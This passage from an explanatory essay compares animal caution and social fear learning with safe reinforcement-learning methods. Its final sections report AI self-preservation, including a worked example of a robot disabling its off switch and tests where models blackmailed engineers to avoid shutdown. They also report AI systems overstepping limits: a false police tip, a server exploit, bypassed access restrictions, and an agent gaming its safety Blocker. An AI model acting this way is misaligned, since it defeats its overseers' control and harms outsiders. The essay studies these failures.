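where μ is the chance of being killed per minute, F is the number of future offspring the animal would lose by dying, and v is the number of offspring that one more seed is worth. Suppose μ is one in 10,000, F is 5 and v is 0.0001. The gerbil then demands 5 seeds per minute. If it already has plenty of food, another seed may be worth only half as much to it, and the price doubles to 10. If its prospects also improve from 5 offspring to 10, the price doubles again.

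Colin Clark named the second effect the *asset-protection principle* in 1994. The more an animal can expect from the future, the more carefully it should protect itself. A hungry animal in poor condition should therefore accept more danger, both because food is worth more to it and because it has less to lose. This prediction concerns danger rather than variance in food, and it does not require the energy-budget rule's survival threshold. Evidence that hungry animals are bolder around predators does not show that they prefer variable food sources.

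### Hunger and the fear of a new object

Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, traced one way hunger makes mice bolder. They repeated the experiment in which a mouse finds a toy brick in a familiar arena, using nine hungry mice and eight that had eaten freely, with no food in the arena. The hungry mice did not approach the brick more often, but they stayed longer and spent more of that time with their tails exposed, a sign of confidence.

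Hunger also made mice bolder when food was available. In a version of the monster task with drops of liquid food, the monster reduced the number of drops well-fed mice collected to almost none. Hungry mice collected more drops, and sooner.

The researchers then measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where it signals threat. When the mice retreated from the brick on their first few visits, dopamine rose about as much in hungry mice as in fed ones. Over later visits, this response faded faster in the hungry mice, so their average response was smaller. In Akiti and colleagues' model, this suggests that hunger reassured the mice faster without changing their initial guess about the threat.

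To test whether the dopamine affected behaviour, Kamath and colleagues used light to activate the dopamine cells of nine hungry mice whenever they came near the brick. They matched the stimulation to the dopamine release caused by a foot shock, which was about as large as a fed mouse's response on its first retreats. The stimulated mice spent less time at the brick and exposed their tails less than nine hungry controls did. Mice in which the light released more dopamine spent less time at the brick. The stimulated mice ate as much as the controls afterwards, so the stimulation had not removed their hunger.

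Finally, the researchers controlled hunger itself through *AgRP neurons*, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal has not eaten. They gave these cells artificial receptors that let a drug switch them on or off.

| Change | Eating | Time at the brick | Tail exposure | Number of visits | Dopamine on retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgRP neurons on, fed mice | more | more | more | no clear change | less |
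| AgRP neurons off, hungry mice | no clear change | less | less | fewer | more |

The mismatch in the second row probably arose because the drug only partly silenced the AgRP neurons, and a few active ones can be enough to drive eating. Tracing experiments suggested that these neurons could lower dopamine through the lateral hypothalamus, but only 3 of the 13 cells tested there responded to AgRP input.

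There is good evidence that this dopamine can make a hungry mouse cautious, but it is less certain that hunger makes mice bold mainly by reducing it. A fed mouse's dopamine response fades as the mouse gets used to the brick, whereas the light triggered a strong response on every visit. That repeated artificial response could keep a mouse away even if hunger normally makes mice bold in some other way. Kamath and colleagues accept that other circuits may contribute, and they did not measure dopamine during the monster task.

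*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, increase the dopamine response to food and suppress the response to other rewards. A hungry mouse thus seems to value food more and the threat less. This agrees with the formula for P, but the experiments do not test the energy-budget rule because the mice did not choose between steady and variable food.

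### Agents that dislike variance

A simple way to make an RL agent avoid variance is to have it maximise

(average return) − k × (variance of the return),

where k sets the strength of the dislike. The patch that gives 4 or 12 has a variance of 16. With k at 0.1 it scores 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the agent takes the certain 8. It does this whether it needs 6 units or 10, and in the second case it starves.

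This *mean-variance* objective also penalizes outcomes that are better than average. An option that gives 8 or 18 with equal probability has a mean of 13 and a variance of 25. With k at 0.25, it scores 6.75, so the agent prefers a certain 8, even though the option never gives less than that. CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes, so it would not rank the certain 8 higher. Aviv Tamar and colleagues tested variance penalties in 2012 on a simulated investment problem. Steady returns have value in themselves there, so the results provide little evidence about an explorer that could be destroyed.

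### Learning the whole distribution

In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced *distributional RL*, in which an agent learns how likely each possible return is, not just the average. One version uses several predictors, each with its own learning speeds for good and bad surprises. A predictor that moves three times as far after a good surprise as after a bad one settles above the average. The table shows where three predictors settle for the two patches.

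| Weight on good and bad surprises | Patch giving 4 or 12 | Patch giving 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 to 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 to 1 | 10 | 8 |

The spread between the predictors tells the agent that the first patch varies.

In 2020 Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recordings of dopamine cells from mice that received drinks of seven unpredictable sizes. The cells switched from a negative to a positive response at different drink sizes, whereas they should all have switched at the same size if every cell compared the drink with the same average. The cells that switched at larger sizes also tended to respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts, and the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of drink sizes from the cells' activity.

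This is fairly strong evidence that dopamine cells carry more than one estimate, but the variety may have another purpose. Heiko Schütt and colleagues argued in 2024 that it could help a limited number of cells cover the range of likely rewards efficiently. Houston and Rosenström describe further models, including one in which the brain learns how variable a reward is to adjust how much it learns from each surprise. The recordings also involved drinks, not threats, so they do not show that mice use a distribution to stay safe.

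Distributional agents have done well on Atari games, but the standard version picks the action with the highest average, so it ranks the two patches equally. To be cautious, it needs another rule that uses the distribution. In 2018 Dabney and colleagues tried several such rules on a few Atari games, and some cautious versions scored higher than the standard one. An agent that knew the distribution could also follow Stephens's rule by choosing the patch most likely to give it what it needs.

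### Agents with a reserve

An agent can follow the energy-budget rule without a built-in preference for variance, as long as it knows its own reserve and is rewarded for surviving. For example, the bird that needs 10 units by dusk has one meal left and must choose between a certain 4 units and an even chance of 2 or 6.

| Reserve before the last meal | Chance of surviving with the certain meal | Chance of surviving with the gamble | Better choice |
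|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% | 100% | either |
| 6 to less than 8 | 100% | 50% | certain meal |
| 4 to less than 6 | 0% | 50% | gamble |
| Less than 4 | 0% | 0% | either |

An ordinary RL agent that earns 1 point for surviving and nothing for starving would learn these percentages as its values, given enough simulated days. It would choose the risky option when its reserve was slightly too low and the safe option when its reserve was just high enough. Its choice would make no difference when its reserve was far from the threshold, as Lim and colleagues argue for animals.

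An agent behaves differently under *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, because it earns reward by bringing its internal state closer to an ideal level. Suppose the ideal is 10 units, the reserve is 4, and the agent's discomfort is the square of the distance between them, or 36. The certain meal raises the reserve to 8 and lowers discomfort to 4. The gamble raises the reserve to 6 or 10, with an average discomfort of 8. The agent takes the certain meal and starves, because its reward doesn't account for the survival threshold. Keramati and Gutkin tested their theory by simulating the behaviour of rats, which does not show whether it would make an exploring agent safer.

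The results from hungry mice suggest another design, in which a low reserve weakens the agent's response to threat but does not change its reward. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens when the reserve runs out. A starving mouse loses little by approaching a possible predator, because it will die anyway if it does not eat. If the landing robot's battery runs flat, someone can carry it to the dock to recharge, but nobody can undo a fall down the stairwell. A robot that copied the mouse would therefore take the greatest risk of falling when its battery was low, to avoid a failure it could recover from.

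## Learning about danger from others

Many animals learn about a danger from companions that have already encountered it. In reinforcement learning, a person or a trained program can play a similar role by warning an agent, blocking its actions or moving it to safety.

### Fear without injury

Monkeys raised in laboratories often have no fear of snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes a 1984 experiment in which Susan Mineka and colleagues let six such monkeys watch their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of them came to fear snakes too, even in new places.

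Experiments by Mineka and Cook suggest that a companion's fear plays the same role as the shock in ordinary fear conditioning. All observers were distressed when they first watched a frightened monkey, but only those that could see the snake that frightened it stayed distressed in later sessions, probably because they had learned to fear the snake itself. One session was enough to produce this fear.

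In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object they saw other monkeys fear. They edited film of two frightened monkeys so that the same behavior appeared to be a reaction to either toy snakes or artificial flowers. Each of 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version, seeing 144 one-minute scenes of fear over 12 sessions. The researchers then tested whether each monkey would reach over the object to get food.

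The monkeys learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when snakes did, so the flowers were not just harder to notice. Like the rats that blamed illness on a taste, these monkeys seem to have inherited an expectation about what is dangerous.

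Blackbirds are less selective. They *mob* predators, calling loudly and swooping at them. In 1978 Eberhard Curio and colleagues put a rotating box between two caged blackbirds, so that one saw a stuffed owl while the other saw a stuffed honeyeater, a harmless Australian bird. The first blackbird mobbed the owl, but to the second it seemed to be mobbing the honeyeater. The second bird later mobbed the honeyeater when alone, and then taught a third to do the same. The false alarm passed along a chain of six birds. Blackbirds even learned to mob a plastic bottle, though less strongly.

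### Rats trust the living

Rats learn from companions mainly what to eat. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes Bennett Galef's discovery that a young rat prefers cocoa-flavoured to cinnamon-flavoured food after meeting a rat that has just eaten cocoa. The young rat learns this preference by smelling the food together with carbon disulphide, a substance in rats' breath.

Rats are much worse at learning from companions what to avoid. In the 1980s Galef's group made some rats ill after a meal and then introduced them to healthy ones. The healthy rats still came to prefer the food the sick rats had eaten.

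A rat whose breath smells of cocoa has survived eating it, at least so far, so a young rat that keeps to its companions' foods can widen its diet without knowing which foods are poisonous. SafeMDP, the algorithm that explores outwards from known safe squares, does something similar, but the rat leaves the testing to others.

The rule fails when a poison acts slowly. *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences* reports that social odours make rodents prefer food laced with warfarin, a rat poison that takes days to kill. In *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*, rats that became ill after eating a companion's food learned to avoid that flavour, but they still relied on companions as much as before, including the one that had misled them.

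### A mother who switches off fear

*Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* describes how a mother rat can stop her young from learning a fear. If a pup between 10 and 15 days old smells an odour and then receives a mild shock, it learns to avoid the odour, but if its mother is there, it learns to prefer the odour.

The mother has the same effect even when anaesthetised, according to *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*. Her smell suppresses the pup's release of corticosterone, a stress hormone that the amygdala needs at this age to learn fear (*Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* traces the pathway). Giving the pup corticosterone just before the shock cancels the mother's effect, and *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* reports that lowering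 the hormone with a drug makes pups learn a preference without her.

Children explore unfamiliar places more readily when a parent is present. According to *The Neurobiology of Infant Attachment-Trauma and Disruption of Parent–Infant Interactions*, a parent calms an infant less effectively if the infant has been raised in adversity.

A pup that depends on its mother for food and warmth may do better to stay attached to her than to learn from every painful event. But her presence does not make the odour safe. If the pup later meets the odour alone, it will approach it even though it was paired with pain. Protection during early exploration can therefore leave a learner ignorant of the dangers it was protected from, and engineers who protect an agent during training face the same problem.

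### A person who blocks the worst actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an RL agent play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty, which gave it the lesson that the rat pup misses. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from the person.

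The catastrophes chosen for the experiments were ones that a last-moment correction could prevent. In *Pong* the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and supervised agents caused none. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, supervision cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

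An earlier Blocker for *Road Runner* failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat an easy level and score more points. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths twentyfold.

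The *Pong* agent never became safe enough to run without the Blocker. It still attempted the catastrophe about once in a hundred episodes, because continued training made it forget the penalty.

Human labour is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. The time a person must spend is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In *Pong* this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would take 110 days.

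Newer methods are meant to use people's time better. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows the person where the agent is heading, so that they can take over before it fails. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) has the robot request help where its actions differ most from the expert's. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup.

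An agent can also learn from demonstrations before it takes any action, but these show what a careful expert did without showing why. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) studies this problem by training agents to imitate a safe teacher on 24 tasks without showing them the teacher's safety rules, then testing them on six other tasks.

### A teacher who resets the learner

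*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares its method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle with training wheels. The teacher has a set of *interventions*, and each one moves the student to a safe state whenever the student enters a danger zone. The student stays safe if the zone contains every harmful state and the student cannot reach any of them from outside the zone in one step. The teacher does not need to know how to do the task.

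Deciding when to loosen the protection is difficult. In a grid world, a gentle intervention moved the student back one step. Students learned to reach the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have been final without the teacher. A stricter intervention sent them back to the start, and they rarely got far enough to find the goal. The best teachers began with the gentle intervention and then switched to the strict one.

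The researchers also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The narrow intervention kept the student within a small region around the landing pad, and the wide one gave it more room.

| Training | Crashes during training | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow intervention only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide intervention only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

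The last method lost little performance and avoided nearly all the crashes. But the teacher had to learn when to switch by trying different schedules on earlier students, and it could rescue a falling spacecraft by setting its speed to zero, which no real instructor can do. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses rules of thumb to adjust a safety budget as the agent learns, so no teacher has to be trained in advance.

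### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what an agent could guarantee if nobody had listed the dangers in advance. Their agent starts with a large collection of possible worlds and updates the probability of each. It gathers the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy that does best in the worst of them. It also draws a world and a model of a *mentor*, such as a person, at random from its beliefs, and lets the mentor choose the next action if these suggest that the mentor would do much better than the agent's own worst case.

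The theory assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall to zero. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never be the first to cause any given event, as long as the event is not too complex for its world models to detect.

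Suppose the landing robot has never driven through the south exit. Its collection of possible worlds includes a twin of the real world that is identical until someone takes that exit, after which all rewards are zero forever. The robot's experience fits both worlds equally well, so it cannot rule out the twin. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the robot considers, and the worst-case value of going south is zero. The robot therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

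The chance that the robot ever breaks the precedent itself is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability it first gave to the twin. If w is 1% and β is 99.99%, the chance is at most 1%. If w is one in a million, the same guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%.

The probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero over time, but Cohen and Hutter could not say how fast. The agent also requires far too much computation to build, except with very simple sets of worlds. Like the rat, it relies on precedent. Once the mentor has driven south and survived, the guarantee no longer rules out the robot doing the same.

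### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the collection of worlds with an assumption they call *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, then using it in a similar situation adds at most

L × (distance between the two situations)

to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant.

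Asking a mentor for help is not enough by itself to keep an agent safe. One proof shows that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action. The agent has never asked for help in most of them, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

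The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that don't match the mentor's answers. Before taking an action, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor what to do, and it also occasionally asks at random.

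The candidate policies keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. In a later paper that improved the method, Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask for help at smaller differences between situations if it will run for longer. If one number describes each situation, and constants and logarithms are ignored, the agent makes about 10 mistakes over 10,000 steps. Each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.1. Over 100 million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001, for a total of at most about 0.01.

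They also proved that this agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even in an environment with traps and no resets. In T steps it asks for help about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times, where n is how many numbers describe a situation. The table shows the share of steps on which it asks, again ignoring constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
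|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |

These are worst-case limits, but they show why Plaut and colleagues do not consider the method ready for use. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a record of past behaviour could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. If it treats a dark stairwell as similar to a dark corridor, it will not ask for help. A simpler test, based on the agent's confidence in its own action, may often be good enough in practice. *YRC-Bench* (2025), which compares rules for handing control to a simulated expert, found that this test often worked as well as more complex ways of detecting unfamiliar situations. But an agent can still be confident in a dangerous action if it has never met that danger before.

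### When the teacher is wrong

A learner that avoids harm by trusting others also takes on their mistakes. The six blackbirds all mobbed the honeyeater, although no honeyeater had harmed them. False reassurance can spread too. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes a finding that monkeys learned little or no fear from watching a frightened companion with a snake if they had first watched a calm one. Learning from the calm companion protects a monkey from a false alarm, but it could be fatal if the snake is dangerous.

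Shared protection in RL has the same weakness. Saunders and colleagues' *Pong* Blocker worked on every agent they tried, so one person's afternoon of work could protect a fleet of robots. But if that Blocker fails to recognise a stairwell, every robot can fall down it. Ten separately trained Blockers might make as many mistakes in total, but would be less likely to all make the same one.

The teacher's fears may also be out of date or suited to a different body. A person might avoid a ramp because it is slippery in shoes, but a robot with rubber tracks could use it safely. A learner cannot tell from the behaviour alone which fears are well founded. In *Anxious behaviour in a demonstrator affects observational learning*, for example, some participants watched a person who looked worried both at a signal that came before a shock and at one that never did.

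One remedy is to copy selectively. In SAGE, the driving system by Hu and colleagues, the agent imitates the expert strongly only where it estimates that the expert's action is better than its own. This works for dangers the agent already understands, but when the expert takes a detour around a danger the agent has never met, the agent may judge the detour a waste of time and would have to try the direct route to discover the danger.

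## What animal caution costs, and whom it protects

Researchers film mice in arenas where nothing can kill them, so these experiments show what cautious animals do but not how often caution saves them. The NeuroAI roadmap's claim that humans "explore the world safely" requires evidence of how often caution works. For animals, some of this evidence comes from biologists who track them in the wild.

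### How many explorers die

Yoder, Marschall and Swanson (2004), in *The Cost of Dispersal*, put radio transmitters on 193 ruffed grouse in Ohio. They treated ground as unfamiliar if it was more than 500 metres from anywhere they had located the bird up to two weeks earlier. On unfamiliar ground, a young bird's risk of being killed by a predator was 3 to 4.5 times as high as on familiar ground, and an adult's was 4 to 7.5 times as high. The birds' speed had a weaker, less consistent effect. About 80% of young grouse leave home in their first autumn, and only 27% of young birds survived a year, compared with 47% of adults. Weaker birds may end up on unfamiliar ground more often, so unfamiliarity may not account for all of the extra risk there.

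Other young animals also die in large numbers. On Kent Island, about 20–30% of young birds survive their first three months out of the nest, according to *Population density and timing of breeding mediate effects of early life conditions*. In *Long-term satellite tracking reveals patterns of long-distance dispersal*, 4 of 16 young Arctic foxes died shortly after leaving the den.

Leaving home is not always so dangerous. Long, Diefenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Risky movements*, tracked 674 young white-tailed deer in Pennsylvania. Among males, 49.9% of those that left home survived the year, compared with 51.6% of those that stayed. Among females, 64.0% of those that left survived, compared with 70.7% of those that stayed, but only 27 left, too few to detect a modest difference. Hunters cause most deer deaths there and predators rarely kill deer of this age, so unfamiliar woods are less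 dangerous for a deer than for a grouse. The healthiest deer may also be the ones that leave. *Determinants of emigration and their impact on survival during dispersal* reports that travelling greatly reduces survival in adult foxes, but reduces it little or not at all in younger ones.

### Caution bought with other animals' deaths

Many young animals die before they can breed, even in a healthy population. The northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, has about seven young in a litter (O'Donnell, Webb and Shine, 2010, *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*). If a quoll population stays the same size and each mother breeds once, on average only two of her seven young survive to breed.

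It can take many such deaths for an inherited fear to spread. Suppose 1,000 mice are born in each generation, and 1% of the first generation are born wary of hawks. Wariness raises a mouse's chance of living to breed from 20% to 40%, and young mice always inherit their parents' wariness or lack of it. The ratio of wary to unwary mice then doubles every generation. Wary mice make up a majority after seven generations and more than 99% after 14. By then, about 1,400 unwary mice have died whom wariness would have saved. Mice born later are protected without having faced that risk, and a biologist who studies only living mice doesn't see the earlier deaths.

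Training a robot in simulation works in a similar way. The landing robot can start work with a policy that took four thousand simulated falls to learn, just as the mouse starts life with a fear that took 1,400 deaths to evolve. Both are protected only against dangers that were present in their training. A young mouse is therefore more like a trained agent adapting to one particular building than an untrained agent.

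The comparison also fails in other ways. Simulated falls hurt nobody, and an RL agent can learn which action led to each fall, whereas a dead mouse passes on nothing about what killed it and selection works only through the survivors. Baldi and Segerie, in an essay comparing safeguards on natural and artificial intelligence, add that engineers can copy an AI system quickly and exactly, which is impossible with a brain. Evolution's advantage is that it trains animals in the real world, so what they inherit can't reflect a simulator's errors, though it can go out of date.

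### When the world changes

Prey often fail to recognise a predator that people have brought from elsewhere, which biologists call *prey naïveté*. Introduced rats have contributed to the extinction of many island birds, mammals and reptiles. They did less damage on islands that already had native rats or land crabs, probably because the local animals had evolved defences against similar animals. Naïveté can fade, but a 2020 review by Andrea Anton and colleagues suggests this may take around 200 generations. Adaptation was much faster in the mouse example, where a useful trait was already present and doubled survival.

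Animals can also lose their fears. On islands with few predators, many species let people come close, which biologists call *island tameness*. In a comparison of 66 lizard species, island species let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland species did, and those farther from the mainland let a person come closer still. Charles Darwin proposed that selection removes needless escapes because they waste time and energy. The loss can be selective, as in the Hawaiian goose, which is still wary of hawks, its main natural predators, but not of mammals.

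Island Conservation (2026) reports that quolls lost their fear of predators only 13 generations after conservationists moved them to islands without any. Unlike mainland quolls, the island quolls no longer avoided the scent of even their natural predators.

A third kind of failure is the *ecological trap*, which an animal can sometimes escape, unlike the traps in RL. In an ecological trap, a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. Mayflies, for example, lay eggs on dry asphalt because it reflects light much as water does. Australian predators make a similar mistake when they eat cane toads, which people brought to Queensland in 1935. A toad looks like food to an animal that eats frogs, but its poison is very different from anything in the native frogs. Yellow-spotted monitor lizards declined by more than 90% after eating toads, according to *Choose your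 meals carefully if you need to coexist*, and several quoll populations died out.

The toads are also a problem for any safety method that assumes similar situations are about equally dangerous. A predator that has safely eaten a hundred frogs has good evidence that the next similar animal is safe to eat, but that evidence is misleading if the animal is a toad.

### Teaching quolls to refuse toads

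O'Donnell and colleagues tried to give quolls the experience with toads that their ancestors had lacked. They fed each of 31 captive-raised quolls a dead toad too small to kill it, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. The method relies on the same kind of learning that makes laboratory rats avoid a taste after illness. A few days later, they released these quolls and 31 untrained ones where toads were common. Other groups then tried the method elsewhere.

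| Trial | Trained quolls | Untrained quolls |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Territory, 2008–09 | daily survival 94% (females), 88% (males) | daily survival 84% (females), 58% (males) |
| Kakadu National Park, 2016 | 3 of 22 still alive at the site after three weeks | toads killed almost all 7 within three days |
| Kakadu National Park, 2017 | 2 of 9 survived | – |
| Baits for wild quolls, Kimberley, 2015–17 | numbers fell by 94% | numbers fell by 65% |

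The first trial gives good evidence that training helped, although its survival rates look too low. At a daily survival rate of 58%, fewer than 1% of the untrained males would last ten days, yet the researchers recorded only 13 deaths among all 62 quolls. Some animals left the area or lost their collars, which probably lowered the estimates. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the groups than for estimating how many quolls died.

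In Kakadu, training quolls to avoid toads did not protect them from dingoes. *Out of the frying pan* reports that the 2016 quolls came from an island without predators and that dingoes killed many of the trained ones, despite some basic training to avoid predators. The quolls were also in unfamiliar territory, and *Using a substitute species to inform translocation of an endangered territorial mammal* likens such moves to "forced dispersal". The toad training did not always last, either. The Australian Department of Agriculture attributes five deaths among the nine quolls released in 2017 to toads. Still, *Avoiding the last supper* (2017) reports parentage tests showing that an earlier group of trained females had children and grandchildren that survived in the wild.

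The Kimberley trial matters most for conservation because nobody can catch and train every wild quoll. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes how researchers put out toad baits for three wild populations before the toads arrived and left four others untreated. The treated populations declined more. The researchers had not assigned populations at random, so this does not show that the baits did harm, but the baits clearly failed to protect the quolls. The dose may have been too low. Most quolls also lost their aversion within 120 days, which would matter more in this trial than in the releases, where trained quolls met toads almost immediately.

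More encouragingly, wild freshwater crocodiles learned to avoid toxic toads without giving up other food. For *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues put out 2,395 toad baits in four gorge systems. The crocodiles soon refused the toads but kept eating chicken.

### The price of too much caution

Animals can also be too afraid. Suppose a mouse loses 1 unit of food each time it flees, being caught would be as bad as losing 200 units, and a rustle in the grass means a predator 1% of the time. If the mouse flees from 100 rustles, it loses 100 units and avoids one capture on average, which would have been as bad as losing 200. The mouse is better off fleeing, even though 99 of its 100 escapes are unnecessary.

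If predators become ten times rarer, the mouse still loses 100 units by fleeing 100 times, but fleeing now saves it only 20 on average. It would do better to ignore the noise, but it can't learn this while it keeps running away. Prey that have had bad experiences with a new predator sometimes overreact in this way and neglect feeding.

The right amount of caution depends on where the animal lives. In a 2019 experiment, Alexandra Ross and colleagues kept bilbies, small burrowing marsupials, in a fenced area with a few feral cats for two years. These bilbies moved about less and spent more time in cover than bilbies that had not lived with cats, and more of them survived when the researchers released them elsewhere. In a place without cats, the same habits would just have left them less time to feed.

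### Whose safety counts

Even well-judged animal caution serves a different purpose from the caution people want in a robot. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, and that may not be its own survival. Many male quolls die soon after breeding. Animals may also take risks for their relatives. According to *Hamilton's rule*, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping a relative spreads when

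rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely they are related (one half for full siblings). For an unrelated stranger, r is about zero, so the rule gives an animal no reason to avoid harming one.

A robot that works among people needs different priorities, because its owner would presumably rather lose the robot than have it hit someone. Suppose the landing robot skids towards the stairwell and can stop only by hitting a person. If its danger signal measures only damage to the robot, the fall counts as −100 and the collision as −5 for a dented bumper. The robot will hit the person, and a larger penalty for falling would make that choice more likely.

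Self-protection could also make the robot resist correction. Once switched off, it earns no more reward, so it could treat the off switch as a trap. Suppose it earns 1 point per step and its discount factor is 0.99, which makes staying on worth 100 points. If it loses 5 points by disabling the switch, it still comes out ahead on average whenever the chance that someone will use the switch is above 5%. If the robot also gives being switched off the same penalty as a fall, −100 points, the threshold drops to 2.5%. Removing that penalty would therefore reduce the problem but not solve it, because the robot would still lose its future reward.

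AI models have already behaved this way in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributes this behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company says its newer models no longer do this. If its explanation is right, a model can learn self-protective behaviour without anyone building in a fear of destruction.

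### Who reports the harm

An engineer could keep the animal mechanism but change what it counts as danger. Mahajan and colleagues' fear system learns from any number that represents pain, and a constrained method can limit any quantity the designer chooses, so both could use harm to other people instead. There is some precedent in nature, since Baldi and Segerie describe an inborn aversion to harming others as a first defence against the misuse of human intelligence. They think it has only partly succeeded, and that building something similar into AI is an open problem.

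If the signal covered all harm to people, a robot that expected to prevent an accident tomorrow would have a reason to resist being switched off today. Counting only harm that the robot itself causes avoids this.

Deciding who supplies the signal is harder. A mouse that burns its paw feels pain at once, but a robot's sensors may not register a stranger's injury at all. A person could watch and label the harm, but as with the *Pong* Blocker, examples take far too long to collect once the agent is careful. The people harmed could report it, but only if they notice.

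Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records listed the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

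This did not put Claude in danger, so a fear of harm to itself would not have helped. For more than eleven weeks, there was also no police complaint to serve as a harm signal. Avoiding unfamiliar situations might have helped, since that caution does not depend on who gets hurt. But Claude would have had to recognise the situation as unfamiliar, and a form for murder tips looks much like any other web form, just as a toad looks much like a frog.

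Recognising possible harm may not be enough either. In a separate analysis of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm when an edited transcript made it clearer that the situation was real, but still took offensive actions.

Anthropic says most of the behaviour in the October report involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also cut off web access in all its internal tests. This protects outsiders during the tests without needing a harm signal, because a model that cannot reach a website cannot submit a form there.
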